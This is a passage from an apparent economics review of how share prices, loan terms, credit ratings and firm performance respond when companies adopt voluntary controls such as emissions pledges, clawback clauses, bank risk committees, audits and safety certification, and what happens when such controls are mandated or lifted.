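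The regulation investors expect may matter more than these choices. A heavy emitter has the most to lose from a future carbon tax, so a pledge that prepares it for one can be worth more than it costs. Schnabel and Hock also found larger gains at companies with higher emissions. Hock told UConn Today that investors welcome companies that reduce their exposure to future legislation (*UConn Business Researchers Discover Voluntary Corporate Climate Goals Are Viewed Favorably*). Jiang and colleagues found that reactions were more favourable for companies that already faced a carbon price, which charges them for part of the harm their emissions cause.

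Attitudes may also have changed over time, but the trend is not steady. Jacobs (2014), in *Shareholder Value Effects of Voluntary Emissions Reduction*, found that reactions to voluntary emissions cuts grew less favourable between 1990 and 2009. Schnabel and Hock report that some of the benefits they measured faded over the years they studied.

On the whole, the pledges were followed by lower emissions. Bauer and colleagues estimate that five years later, companies that made a pledge had emissions about 12% lower than companies that did not. Jiang and colleagues also found lower emissions per dollar of revenue, though in their most demanding comparison the drop was significant only for the companies whose shares had fallen most. Among companies whose shares had fallen, significant cuts came only from those that tied executives' pay to environmental and social goals, which gave managers a personal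 reason to spend money that shareholders would rather have kept.

### Clawback clauses

A clawback clause mainly protects a company's shareholders, whereas emission cuts mostly help people outside the company. The clause lets the board take back an executive's bonus if the company later has to correct its published accounts (a restatement). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already made chief executives and finance chiefs return incentive pay when misconduct led to a restatement, but it left enforcement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act called for a rule that would make companies adopt and enforce clawbacks themselves, but the rule was still not in force in 2018. Many companies adopted clauses anyway. By 2013 about 45% of the non-financial companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, had one, according to *Not all clawbacks are the same*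 (Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu, 2018). Companies that adopted after 2010 were early, but they knew that a mandate was probably coming.

Shareholders seem to like clawback provisions. *Valuation Consequences of Clawback Provisions* (Iskandar-Datta and Jia, 2013) compared companies that adopted one with similar companies that did not, and found that adopters' shares rose significantly. Companies that had previously restated their accounts gained most. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices also narrowed at those companies, which usually means that dealers worry less about trading against someone who knows more. Chief executives did not get higher pay to make up for the risk of having to return some of it. Among listed property companies, *The valuation effect and consequences of clawback adoption* (2024) also reports gains from strong clauses, particularly where restatements were more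 likely and disclosure was poorer.

The wording makes a difference. Erkens and colleagues analysed the text of 4,464 voluntary clauses and scored each one on five features:

- which kinds of pay the company can recover
- which employees the clause covers
- how far it obliges the company to act
- how many years back it reaches
- which events trigger it

Companies with strong clauses later had fewer restatements than matched companies without a clause, but companies with weak clauses did not, so adopting a weak clause looks symbolic.

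Investors who react to a strong clause may be responding partly to a wider accounting reform that the clause makes visible. An executive who could lose a bonus because of someone else's accounting mistake should want more pay in return, yet pay fell after companies adopted strong clauses. Erkens and colleagues infer that these companies were also tightening their accounting in other ways, which made mistakes less likely.

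More than half of companies had not adopted a clawback by 2013, which is odd if clawbacks raise share prices. Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani (2025), in *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions*, offer a possible reason. When the SEC proposed a mandatory rule much stricter than most voluntary clauses, companies without a clause gained 0.6%, and the gains were largest where management was most powerful. Companies that already had a clause showed no significant reaction. Executives would have to give the money back, so powerful executives may have blocked a control that their shareholders wanted. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn's companies with weak shareholder rights did the reverse and adopted a control that their shareholders did not want. In both cases, managers' own interests and their freedom to pursue them help to explain the decision.

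### What lenders do

A lender gains nothing when a company does unusually well but can lose a great deal if the company fails, so it may value a control that shareholders would reject. Suppose a company owes its bank $100 million. In a normal year it will be worth $150 million, but there is a 10% chance that it will be worth only $60 million, in which case the bank takes everything and loses $40 million. A control that costs $4 million would reduce that chance to 5%.

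| | Shareholders expect | Bank expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $45.0 million | $96.0 million | $141.0 million |
| Control, same loan terms | $43.7 million | $97.8 million | $141.5 million |
| Control, repayment cut by $1.5 million | $45.1 million | $96.4 million | $141.5 million |

The control is worth having overall, but without a discount the shareholders pay for it and the bank gets the benefit. If the bank lowers what the company owes by $1.5 million, both gain. Such a discount is part of G, the extra profit from sales and cheaper finance. The bank will offer it only if it can tell that the company has adopted the control.

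Chan, Chen and Chen (2013), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on bank loan contracting*, found that banks offer better terms after companies adopt clawbacks. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016), the researchers matched companies with and without clauses, 147 in all, and examined 1,566 loan facilities from 2000 to 2009, before the Dodd-Frank Act called for mandatory clawbacks. Interest rates fell by 33 basis points, or 0.33 percentage points, after adoption. HKUST calls this a 24% decrease in the cost of debt. That implies a starting figure of about 1.4 percentage points, which is presumably the margin that banks charge over a benchmark rate. On a $100 million loan, the company would save $330,000 a year.

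Loans also ran longer and were less likely to require collateral. But banks added more financial covenants (promises to keep measures such as debt or earnings within set limits) and more clauses that tie the interest rate to figures in the company's accounts. Both depend on reliable accounts, so their wider use suggests that banks trusted the accounts more than before. The effects were stronger at companies with a higher risk of restatement, where shareholders also gained most.

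Chan and colleagues warn that executives who can no longer safely adjust the accounts may cut research spending instead to hit their earnings targets. They also ruled out better corporate governance as the cause of the cheaper loans, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion by Erkens and colleagues that strong clauses come with wider reforms. The two teams studied different years and outcomes, though, and a bank may reward the reform regardless of which part of it was effective.

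The bank results deserve some extra weight because banks see private information about a company's managers and finances. The results also agree with the credit-rating evidence from Britain's voluntary audits.

Option prices can also isolate investors' fear of a large loss, because some options pay out only if a share falls sharply. *Does Enterprise Risk Management Bolster Investor Confidence* (Neel and Xu, 2025) found that option prices implied less fear of a crash after firms announced a company-wide system for managing risk.

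### Whether outside checking explains the pattern

The evidence is mixed on whether investors reward controls that an outsider can verify and ignore the rest. Some findings fit that pattern. Weak clawback clauses did not improve the quality of companies' accounts, and the vague Ceres principles did not move share prices. Klassen and McLaughlin's *The Impact of Environmental Management on Firm Performance* (1996) found share-price gains after companies won environmental awards, which outside bodies hand out. But *How Does the Stock Market React to Announcements of Environmental Initiatives*, by Jacobs, Singhal and Subramanian, found no significant difference in the market's reaction to 417 initiatives that companies reported themselves and 363 awards and certificates. It also found that LEED certificates, which outside assessors award to green buildings, had no effect on share prices.

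The evidence on emissions targets counts more directly against the idea. Jiang and colleagues found that shares fell 0.62 percentage points further when an outside auditor had checked the company's emissions figures, and 0.48 points further when the company had been publishing them for longer.

The formula for abnormal returns explains this. Outside checking raises q₁, the probability investors assign to the company carrying out the control, but does not change the sign of V. If an emissions target would cost a company 1% of its value and nobody expected it, a pledge that investors think 20% likely to be kept lowers the share price by 0.2%, and an audited pledge they think 80% likely to be kept lowers it by 0.8%. If an unexpected clawback clause would add 1%, the same rise in probability increases the gain from 0.2% to 0.8%. Checking therefore helps the company when the control protects its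 shareholders or lenders, and hurts it when most of the benefit goes to outsiders who do not pay for it.

The evidence from oil and gas companies does not fit this account. *An Analysis of Carbon Reduction Pledges* (Desai, Lam and colleagues, 2023) found that investors reacted worse to net-zero pledges when the company had no board committee to monitor progress, or had not tied executives' pay to the target. If investors had objected only to the cost of the pledges, they should have reacted less badly to the less believable ones. They may have seen a pledge without these measures as a sign of careless management. The sample is small (32 companies by Jiang and colleagues' count), so the result may also be noise.

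ISO 14001 doesn't fit either. Outside auditors issue every certificate, yet two American studies disagree on whether certification raises or lowers the share price. Investors can trust the certificate but must still guess how many customers will care about it.

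## What happened to early adopters when a mandate came, loomed or was lifted

When a company announces a control, its share price reacts to every part of V at once: the cost, the accidents avoided, the customers won and the chance of a later law. The reaction to sudden news about a mandate is easier to interpret, because the early adopter has already paid for its control and the news changes only p, the probability of a mandate. The change in its share price relative to similar companies then depends on A, its advantage over a firm that waited. If a vote raises p by 30 percentage points and early adopters gain 1.5% by that measure, investors put A at 5% of the company's value.

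### A carbon market that never arrived

On Friday 26 June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions, tightened the cap over forty years to as much as 83% below the 2005 level, and let companies trade permits to emit. Neither chamber of Congress had passed such a scheme before, and the result was uncertain until the day of the vote. The House voted after the stock exchanges had closed, so investors first reacted on Monday.

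Two voluntary programmes were already running. Members of the Chicago Climate Exchange, which began trading in 2003, made legally binding commitments to cut their emissions in small yearly steps to 6% below a 1998–2001 baseline by 2010. They traded emission allowances with one another, and independent auditors checked their figures. Climate Leaders, the EPA programme whose new members' shares fell about 1% when they joined, let each company propose its own target and did not require an outside check.

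At the time of the vote, 40 members of the exchange and 57 Climate Leaders companies that had at least set a target had suitable American share listings. Excluding companies with other important news in those few days reduces the groups to 31 and 41. Each company's normal return comes from a line fitted over the previous 100 trading days. The line accounts for the market's return and for differences in how shares move between small and large companies, and between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to book value.

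Over the two trading days after the vote, exchange members gained 0.92% more than the line predicts. Part of that gain arose because members were overrepresented in industries that did well on the news. Adjusting for the returns of 25 industries lowers the figure to 0.82%, with 24 of the 31 companies doing better than predicted. Climate Leaders companies gained 0.41% before the industry adjustment, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

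The exchange members' gain is fragile. After the full industry adjustment it is significant only at the 10% level, and the first day's gain alone is not significant. The evidence for a difference between the programmes is weaker still. By the rough arithmetic used for the cement company, the noise in a two-day average is about 0.38% for 31 companies and 0.33% for 41, so the noise in the difference is about 0.5%. The difference itself, before the industry adjustment, is also about 0.5%. The gain was significant in one group and not in the other, but that does not establish that investors treated the two groups differently.

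If exchange members did gain more from the vote than Climate Leaders companies, there are two likely reasons. The bill would have created a trading scheme with verified emissions, which exchange members had already practised, while a Climate Leaders target gave a company no experience of trading. Investors could also be fairly sure that exchange members had made their cuts, because their emissions were verified. We can't tell from the comparison which reason mattered, since the exchange offered both trading experience and verification and Climate Leaders offered neither. We also can't tell whether membership prepared companies for the bill. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply may have been the ones willing to sign a binding commitment, in which case the vote raised the value of an advantage they had before they joined.

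Share prices on the days companies joined are a further clue to what investors had expected. Suppose that joining either programme costs a noticeable amount, and investors do not punish a company for preparing for the kind of law they think is coming.

| What investors expected | Shares on joining the exchange | Shares on joining Climate Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon law | Fall | Fall |
| A carbon tax or direct limits | Do worse than Climate Leaders | No fall |
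| A permit market | No fall | Do worse than the exchange |
| What happened | No measurable change (20 companies) | −1.0% (58 companies) |

Only the third row fits. On this reading, investors had expected a permit market for years, and the cost of joining the exchange roughly cancelled the expected benefit until the House vote raised that benefit. But 20 companies are too few to be sure there was no fall. By the same rough arithmetic, the noise over three days is about 0.6%, which could easily hide a real loss of 0.5%.

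Gans and Hintermann (2013), in *Market Effects of Voluntary Climate Action by Firms*, reached a more favourable conclusion, that investors reacted very positively both when companies joined the exchange and when the House voted. They compared monthly returns and did not exclude companies with other news. Only the last two of June 2009's 22 trading days came after the vote. Unrelated news moves a company's share price by about 7% in a month, compared with about 2% in two days, so monthly returns mostly reflect other events. With daily prices, the reaction to the vote remains but is modest, and the reaction to joining disappears.

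The pattern was similar after other sudden threats of regulation. After the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India, investors expected tighter rules for the whole chemical industry, and companies that had disclosed more fared better than the rest. The same was true in 1986, when Congress passed a law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites. When Russia unexpectedly ratified the Kyoto climate treaty in 2004, shares of companies that reported their emissions through the Carbon Disclosure Project rose.

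But the advantage lasts only as long as the threat of a mandate. Support for Waxman-Markey faded, and Senate Democrats abandoned the bill on 22 July 2010. The EPA announced the end of Climate Leaders that September. In November the Chicago Climate Exchange announced its closure, saying that without a law companies no longer wanted to trade. Its allowances had once sold for as much as $7.50 a tonne and ended close to zero. Members had spent seven years preparing for a federal carbon market that never opened, and any premium investors had put on their shares for being ready presumably disappeared as a mandate became less likely.

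### Banks that had a risk committee and banks that had to create one

The Dodd-Frank Act did take effect, so researchers can measure outcomes at the companies themselves. From July 2010 the law required every publicly traded bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, made up of directors who oversee how the bank measures and limits its risks. The committee had to be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent chair, and include at least one risk management expert. Some banks already had a risk committee.

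Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, studied 52 banks that were above the $10 billion line both when the law passed and when regulators applied it. Of these, 38 had a committee in 2010 and 14 had to create one. The researchers measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price varied from day to day, and also by tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. They left out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance, so a bank that formed its committee in 2012 contributed data up to 2010 and from 2013.

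Risk fell in both groups after 2010, and slightly more at the banks that already had committees. The difference was not significant, so creating a committee under the law did not make a bank measurably safer. But the banks that already had committees had seen a larger rise in risk during the financial crisis, so their risk had further to fall. Balasubramanyan and colleagues therefore repeated the test without 2008 and 2009, and again found no effect on share-price risk.

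Their second test is a regression discontinuity at the $10 billion threshold. A bank with $9 billion in assets is much like one with $11 billion, but only the larger one falls under the rule, so if committees reduce risk, it should drop at the threshold. The researchers found no drop. To have enough banks, they included those with assets from $3 billion to $17 billion, which weakens the claim that banks on the two sides were alike.

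Banks with more than $50 billion in assets also had to have a chief risk officer. The first method showed that risk rose by about a quarter of its typical level after the appointment, but the group required to appoint one included only four banks.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a bank becomes safer when it chooses a committee freely. A comparison using records of large banks from 2003 to 2018 bears on that question. It compares each bank before and after it created its committee, subtracting changes common to all large banks that year, and treats committees that began before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as forced.

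| Outcome after the bank created a committee | Voluntary, before 2010 | Forced, 2010 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the worst days | Smaller | No significant change |
| Day-to-day variation in share price | Larger | No significant change |
| Return on equity | Lower | No significant change |
| Share return | Lower | No significant change |
| Bad loans, where more members had risk expertise | Fewer | No significant change |
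| Share return relative to risk, where more members had risk expertise | Higher | No significant change |

In the first four rows, voluntary committees look like insurance, because they were associated with smaller extreme losses and lower returns. The members' expertise seems to have mattered more than the committee's existence. Moving from no qualified members to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets, compared with an average of 0.5% at banks with committees in 2006. Under the mandate, however, more expertise was associated with larger loan losses and higher profits, which suggests those banks took more risk.

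This evidence has limits. It leaves out the earliest adopters, because the records don't cover the period before they had a committee. Banks also chose when to create voluntary committees, perhaps as part of a wider effort to control risk. And large banks that had a committee in 2006 came through the financial crisis no better than those without one.

The two sets of results are compatible if most banks had judged their own needs correctly. In 2006 the banks with committees were larger, had more complicated businesses, and held less capital to absorb losses. A bank that mainly lends to local firms can follow its risks through its ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) needs estimates of future losses, and directors who understand them. In that case, a mandate imposes the control on banks for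 which R, the fall in expected losses, is close to zero. Alternatively, the banks forced to set up committees may have given them little power, although bank supervisors would have made that difficult.

Interviews with risk committee chairs in 2017 suggest that the committees' work had changed, but not that the committees had become a formality. The chairs estimated that regulatory matters took up 54% of their meeting time on average. None said that their board would return the work to the audit committee if the mandate ended, even where the board had a risk committee because of the law. The chairs are not neutral about the value of their own committees, but the banks' behaviour also suggests that boards value them. By 2018, 54% of publicly traded banks below the $10 billion threshold had a risk committee that the rule did not require.

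An early adopter might still have saved money by avoiding a rush. With Dodd-Frank this saving was probably small, because banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets had until July 2015 to comply, almost five years after the law passed. Banks that waited could also copy how others ran their committees. A is likely to be smaller when a mandate gives longer notice.

### Companies that already met the Sarbanes-Oxley rules

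The accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 led to two sets of American rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required certified accounts and better internal controls, among other things. The stock exchanges then required most companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning people without significant ties to the company or its managers. Many companies already met the board requirement.

*Corporate Governance and Firm Value* (Chhaochharia and Grinstein, 2007) compared the share returns of companies that would have to change a great deal under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with those of companies that would have to change little. It measured returns from November 2001, when the energy company Enron admitted that its accounts were wrong, to October 2002. The long window avoids having to guess when investors learned that the law was coming. Earlier researchers who did guess picked different days,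 and so disagreed about whether the law raised or lowered share prices overall.

The "least compliant" label is based on proxies for each rule. For the board rules, a firm gets the label if it has at most one of four features, such as a majority of independent directors or a fully independent audit committee. For the fraud rules, it gets the label if it shows signs of past trouble.

| Companies with the most to change | Number | Return over the year, compared with matched companies |
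|---|---|---|
| Chief executive sold shares shortly before a large price fall | 72 | +13.9% |
| Had corrected their published accounts | 312 | +8.5% |
| Had few independent directors | 237 | +6% |
| Had recently changed auditor | 87 | −0.2%, not significant |

So the companies that had waited did better than the ones that were already compliant, the opposite of the carbon result. This doesn't mean that early compliance was a mistake. Suppose independent directors add $6 million to the value of a $100 million company by stopping managers from wasting money. A company that appointed them early is already worth $106 million. When the law forces a similar company to appoint them, that company's value rises from $100 million to $106 million, while the early adopter's doesn't change. The early adopter gained its $6 million sooner, but the event study shows a gain only for the company that waited.

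A mandate should lower the share price of companies that waited if the control costs shareholders money, as carbon cuts do, and raise it if the control protects shareholders and managers have been blocking it. Shares in companies without a clawback clause rose when the regulator proposed making one compulsory, which fits the second case, where holding out had not been saving owners money.

The result depends on company size. Among small companies, those with less independent boards lost about 12% over the year relative to those with more independent ones. Chhaochharia and Grinstein suggest that small companies find it harder to attract qualified directors and that the rules cost them more relative to their size. Small early adopters therefore did have an advantage. The comparison leaves out any costs that the rules imposed equally on all companies, and other things can move share prices over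 a year. Companies with past scandals, for instance, might have been recovering anyway, although the researchers allowed for past performance when they matched the companies whose executives had sold shares.

Accounting results over a longer period look worse for the companies that had to change. Tosun (2021), in *Changes in corporate governance*, followed 301 American companies that lacked a majority of independent directors before 2003 and 671 similar ones that had it, from 1998 to 2009. In the first group, the average share of independent directors rose from 49% to 68%. The simplest test found no significant difference between the two groups in how profitability changed. Tosun then took into account how independent each board was. Among the companies that had not complied before 2003, more independence went with higher returns on assets before that year, but with lower returns and slower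 sales growth afterwards. Tosun concludes that greater board independence helps companies that choose it and harms those that have it imposed. The harm was greatest for small companies, companies in financial difficulty and those that had to change most.

That conclusion needs some caution because of another selection effect. The law required at least half the board to be independent, but companies still chose how far to exceed that minimum, and those in trouble may have appointed more outsiders as a result. To address this, Tosun predicts board independence from whether a company had met an earlier rule on audit committees, and gets similar results. But companies that had not met the earlier rule may have differed in other ways too. Tosun also divides each company's return by its industry average, which gives extreme values when that average is close to zero.

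### The cost to companies just over the line

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes managers assess their internal financial controls, allows a sharper comparison because some companies could delay complying. Those with a public float (the value of shares in outside investors' hands) under $75 million could delay compliance altogether, and foreign companies under $700 million could delay the auditor's report on the controls. *The effect of SOX section 404* uses these thresholds to separate the section's effect from that of the rest of the Act. The rule led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, as intended, but it also imposed real costs and on balance lowered the market value of small companies. Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* describes a study of the same section in which audit fees roughly doubled.

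Companies near the threshold behaved as if the control was not worth its cost. Some stayed small on purpose by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders, reducing the number of shares that outsiders held, and even publishing more bad news. The threshold also affected how they raised money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) points out that selling new shares brings a company closer to the threshold and borrowing does not, so a company just below it has a reason to prefer debt.

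This behaviour makes comparisons across the line harder, because the companies just below it include those that tried hardest to stay there. It also shows something that surveys of managers might miss, since a company that gives up investments to avoid a control would not have adopted it voluntarily. Much of the cost of setting up internal controls is the same whatever the company's size. If a control costs $1 million a year and prevents annual losses of 0.2% of the company's value, it breaks even at a value of $500 million and loses money for any smaller company. A large company may therefore be right to adopt a control early even if a smaller rival is right to wait.

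### When Britain made the audit optional

Britain has gradually lifted its compulsory audit for smaller private companies. Since 1994 the government has exempted those with turnover below a set limit, which it has raised several times, from £90,000 at first to £5.6 million in 2004.

*Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* compares the credit ratings of 5,139 companies newly exempt from mandatory audits in 2003 and 2004. In the first year of the exemption, 3,440 companies (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it. Ratings rose among the companies that kept it, even after Lennox and Pittman allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. For these companies, only the freedom to refuse the audit was new. Ratings fell among the companies that dropped it, but that result is harder to interpret because they lost the assurance of an audit and sent a bad signal at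 the same time.

Making a control optional can reveal information about borrowers. Suppose that of 100 small companies, 80 are sound, each with a 2% chance of defaulting on its loans in a given year, and 20 are shaky, each with a 12% chance. Suppose also that sound companies are more likely to keep an audit once it is optional, and that lenders can't otherwise tell the two kinds apart.

| | Sound | Shaky | Average chance of default |
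|---|---|---|---|
| Audit compulsory, all 100 companies | 80 | 20 | 4.0% |
| Audit optional, 67 companies keep it | 60 | 7 | 3.0% |
| Audit optional, 33 companies drop it | 20 | 13 | 5.9% |

The companies' finances are the same in all three rows, and the average over all 100 is still 4%, so the unaudited companies lose as much as the audited ones gain from cheaper loans. The 20 sound companies that dropped the audit, perhaps because they had no plans to borrow, now look worse than they are.

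Read from the bottom up, the table shows the size of the signal that early adopters lose under a mandate. Lenders put the default risk of the 67 companies that volunteered at 3%. Once the law makes the other 33 buy an audit too, lenders put all 100 back at 4%. The signalling part of G ends when the mandate takes effect, and A has to include that loss. A company should oppose a mandate if it gains mainly because its certificate distinguishes it, and welcome one if it gains because its rivals would struggle to comply.

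Companies did differ while the audit was compulsory, but the difference was harder to see. According to Lennox's article for ISCA, the companies that would later keep the audit paid an average fee of £5,680 in 2003, and those that would drop it paid £4,270. The gap remained after allowing for company size and audit firm. The reluctant companies seem to have bought the cheapest audit that satisfied the law. A company can therefore still stand out under a mandate by doing more than it requires, if outsiders notice. Ratings moved in 2004, which suggests that the raters had not yet learned all they could from the fees.

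*The Impact of Filing Micro-Entity Accounts and the Disclosure of Reporting Accountants* looks at much smaller British companies, some of which name an outside accountant on their accounts without having an audit. The credit scorer did not give them higher scores for this, perhaps because any company can name an accountant, just as any company can get a lenient audit.

None of this proves that audits should be optional. Lennox also gives the argument for requiring them, which is that people such as future investors and lenders use audited accounts without paying for the audit, so companies left to choose will buy too few. Lennox thinks this argument is weak where few outsiders benefit without contributing, as may be true of a small family firm. When the British limit rose again in 2016, to £10.2 million, the credit agency Graydon warned that companies that dropped their audits could find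 it harder to get credit and supplies (Accountancy Age, *Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy*, 2016). Graydon sells credit ratings and so benefits from having more audited accounts to work with, but the penalty it warned of had already appeared in 2004.

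## Profits and survival of adopters compared with similar firms

Share prices and credit ratings reflect what investors and lenders expect a control to do. Company accounts show sales and profits over the following years, and employment records show which firms were still operating at the end. But many things besides the control can change a firm's profits over four years, so the results depend heavily on which firms the researchers use for comparison.

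### Manufacturers with a safety certificate

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, searched websites, annual reports and news archives for safety certificates among 8,477 manufacturers listed in the United States. They found that 374 had obtained at least one between 1999 and 2011. Of these, 211 had both a known certification date and usable accounts.

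Preparing for certification takes six to eighteen months, so the researchers followed each company from two years before certification to two years after. They compared it with a group of companies, 28 on average, that were in the same industry, had between half and twice its assets, and had started with nearly the same performance. If a certified company's return on assets rose from 8% to 9.5% while its comparison group's median rose from 8% to 8.1%, its abnormal gain was 1.4 percentage points.

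| Measure | Median abnormal change over the four years | Companies that beat their comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | +1.95 points | 57% |
| Operating income per employee | +$3,110 | 59% |
| Return on assets | +1.41 points | 59% |

A company with $1 billion in assets would earn about $14 million more a year at the median gain. But about four in ten certified companies did worse than their comparison group.

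Lo and colleagues also counted violations of federal workplace safety rules, which fell relative to the comparison companies by the year of certification. The violation counts let them test three theories about what a certificate does. If it is only a signal to customers, sales should rise and nothing else should change. If safety takes workers' time away from production, productivity and profit should fall as safety improves. If plants are safe because managers have their processes under control, safety, sales, productivity and profit should all improve. All four improved, as the third theory predicts. The timing also fits that theory, since productivity started to rise while companies were still preparing for certification, and sales growth rose mainly in the year after they received the certificate.

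The gains in profit and safety were larger at companies that spent heavily on research or employed many workers relative to their assets, which Lo and colleagues take as signs of complex operations. They also expected larger gains where processes are tightly coupled, meaning that there is so little slack between steps that a fault spreads quickly. Their evidence came from inventories, which give workers some slack. Companies whose inventories fluctuated most gained more profit, and inventory levels helped to explain the safety gains. For profit, though, complexity and coupling each accounted for only about 3% of the variation between companies.

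The researchers checked whether the certified companies were already pulling ahead in the year before the study period and found no abnormal change. That rules out a long-running trend but not a change that began when the companies started preparing for certification. For example, a new management team might seek a safety certificate in its first year and also close an unprofitable product line.

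The size of the gain is another reason for caution. A company counts as certified from its first certificate, which may cover only one of its plants. If that plant holds a tenth of the company's assets, its return would have to rise by 14 points to raise the company's return by 1.4 points. A safety system is unlikely to do that, so some of the gain probably came from other changes at the company.

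The safety result is also based on very few violations. Two years before certification, these companies had 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 in their industries. At the lower rate, a company with 10,000 employees would have one violation about every eleven years. Inspectors also record violations only at workplaces they visit, so injury records are a better guide to whether certification protects workers.

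Firms often hold more than one certificate, too. Ferrón Vílchez and Darnall (2014), in *Two are Better Than One*, surveyed 2,619 factories in six countries and found that those with both a quality system and an environmental system were more likely to have good business results than those with one or neither. They argue that the routines a factory learns for one system make the other easier to run. Another possible explanation is that well-run factories collect more certificates, although the researchers tried to correct for this. Lo and colleagues allowed for other certificates when they asked why some companies gained more than others, but not when they calculated the average gains. The gains they attribute to the safety certificate may therefore come from a quality certificate obtained at the same time.

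### Lower returns now, higher returns expected later

In 1991 the EPA started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The national goals were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 from 1988 levels. About 1,300 companies joined, and the EPA gave them certificates and favourable publicity. They did not have to accept individual targets and could leave without penalty.

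Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied US chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and adjusted for differences between participants and non-participants. Joining the program lowered toxic releases and current return on investment, but raised the long-run profitability that investors expected.

In terms of the expression for V, companies paid C immediately, and investors expected G and pA later. Khanna and Damon found that companies joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid liabilities and compliance costs under mandatory rules. Those rules were already coming, because the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments covered many of the programme's 17 chemicals. The companies that joined Climate Leaders a decade later had no such law to prepare for, and their shares fell. Three years of data are too few to show whether the chemical companies ever earned the profits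 investors expected.

Researchers also disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47% between 1991 and 1995, and the EPA announced that the country had met the 50% goal a year early. But the EPA measured progress from 1988, so its total includes cuts that companies made before the programme began.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, examined 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had joined the EPA program. (This is Neha Khanna; the 1999 study is by Madhu Khanna.) Only some of the facilities had made their own commitments to the EPA. Emissions fell, but a facility's commitment was not associated with the decline, and the researchers concluded that the cuts probably had other causes.

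This comparison would miss a programme's effect if a company joined and then told all its plants to cut emissions, because its committed and uncommitted plants would improve together. Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna included facilities whose parent companies never joined, and found in 2009 that participation was associated with lower emissions. Their wider comparison can detect company-wide effects, but other differences between companies that joined and companies that did not can again affect the results.

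The dispute also affects the profit result. If joining did not change what companies did at their plants, the joiners' lower returns more likely came from some other difference between them and non-joiners than from joining itself.

### Insurers that manage their risks together

Many companies leave each risk to the department that knows it best, such as lawsuits to the legal department and exchange rates to the finance department. Under enterprise risk management, one office, often led by a chief risk officer, looks at all the risks together. Eckles, Hoyt and Miller (2011) argue in *The Impact of Enterprise Risk Management on the Marginal Cost of Reducing Risk* that this approach lets firms reduce risk more for the same money.

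These invented amounts illustrate their model. An insurer's legal department has a 20% chance of losing $6 million. Its underwriting department has a 12% chance of losing $10 million and an 8% chance of losing $15 million. Insuring against any one of these losses at a fair price costs $1.2 million.

| Who spends the $2.4 million | Losses insured | Loss the company still faces | Standard deviation of that loss |
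|---|---|---|---|
| Each department spends half | $6 million and $15 million | 12% chance of $10 million | $3.2 million |
| One central office | $10 million and $15 million | 20% chance of $6 million | $2.4 million |

The expected remaining loss is $1.2 million either way, but the company's loss varies about a quarter less with the central office. The legal department would never choose this, because it would give up its own cover to protect underwriting.

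Eckles and colleagues tested the idea on publicly traded American insurers between 1990 and 2008. They searched news archives and company filings for the first sign that an insurer had adopted the system. To reduce the selection effect, they estimated how likely each insurer was to adopt, using its size, its complexity and the years when regulators and rating agencies began pressing for better risk management. They then corrected for that likelihood when comparing adopters with other insurers. Adopters' share prices became less volatile, and the reduction grew over time. The ratio of return on assets to volatility also rose.

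That ratio can rise without any increase in profit. If an insurer keeps earning 4% on its assets while its volatility falls from 40% to 36%, the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.11. The result is therefore better news for lenders and policyholders than for shareholders, and it agrees with the option-price evidence that investors became less afraid of a crash.

Evidence on market value is divided. Hoyt and Liebenberg found that among 117 insurers, those with enterprise risk management were valued about 20% higher relative to their assets. Beasley, Pagach and Warr found no significant share-price reaction to 120 announcements of chief risk officer appointments. If adopting enterprise risk management added 20% to a company's value, such announcements should move share prices a lot, unless investors already expected nearly all of them. The simpler explanation is that companies that were already more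 valuable tended to adopt it. But some of the announcements came from companies outside insurance, where the benefits may differ.

### Survival in Oregon

Financial accounts exist mainly for large companies that are still in business. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) instead used Oregon's records to study more than 100,000 organisations of all sizes from 1989 to 2014. It found that, in general, those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive and survived for a shorter time.

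The researchers measured safety by workers' claims for disabling injuries, which keep someone off work for at least three days or are expected to cause permanent disability. These are harder for employers to hide than minor injuries such as a cut finger. An organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner.

According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. The advantage was largest at older and larger organisations. Among those with more than 100 employees, claims were associated with better survival until they cost just over $9 million a quarter, a level almost no organisation would reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees had little or no survival advantage from claims. High claim costs were more likely to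 shorten the survival of young, small or fast-growing organisations.

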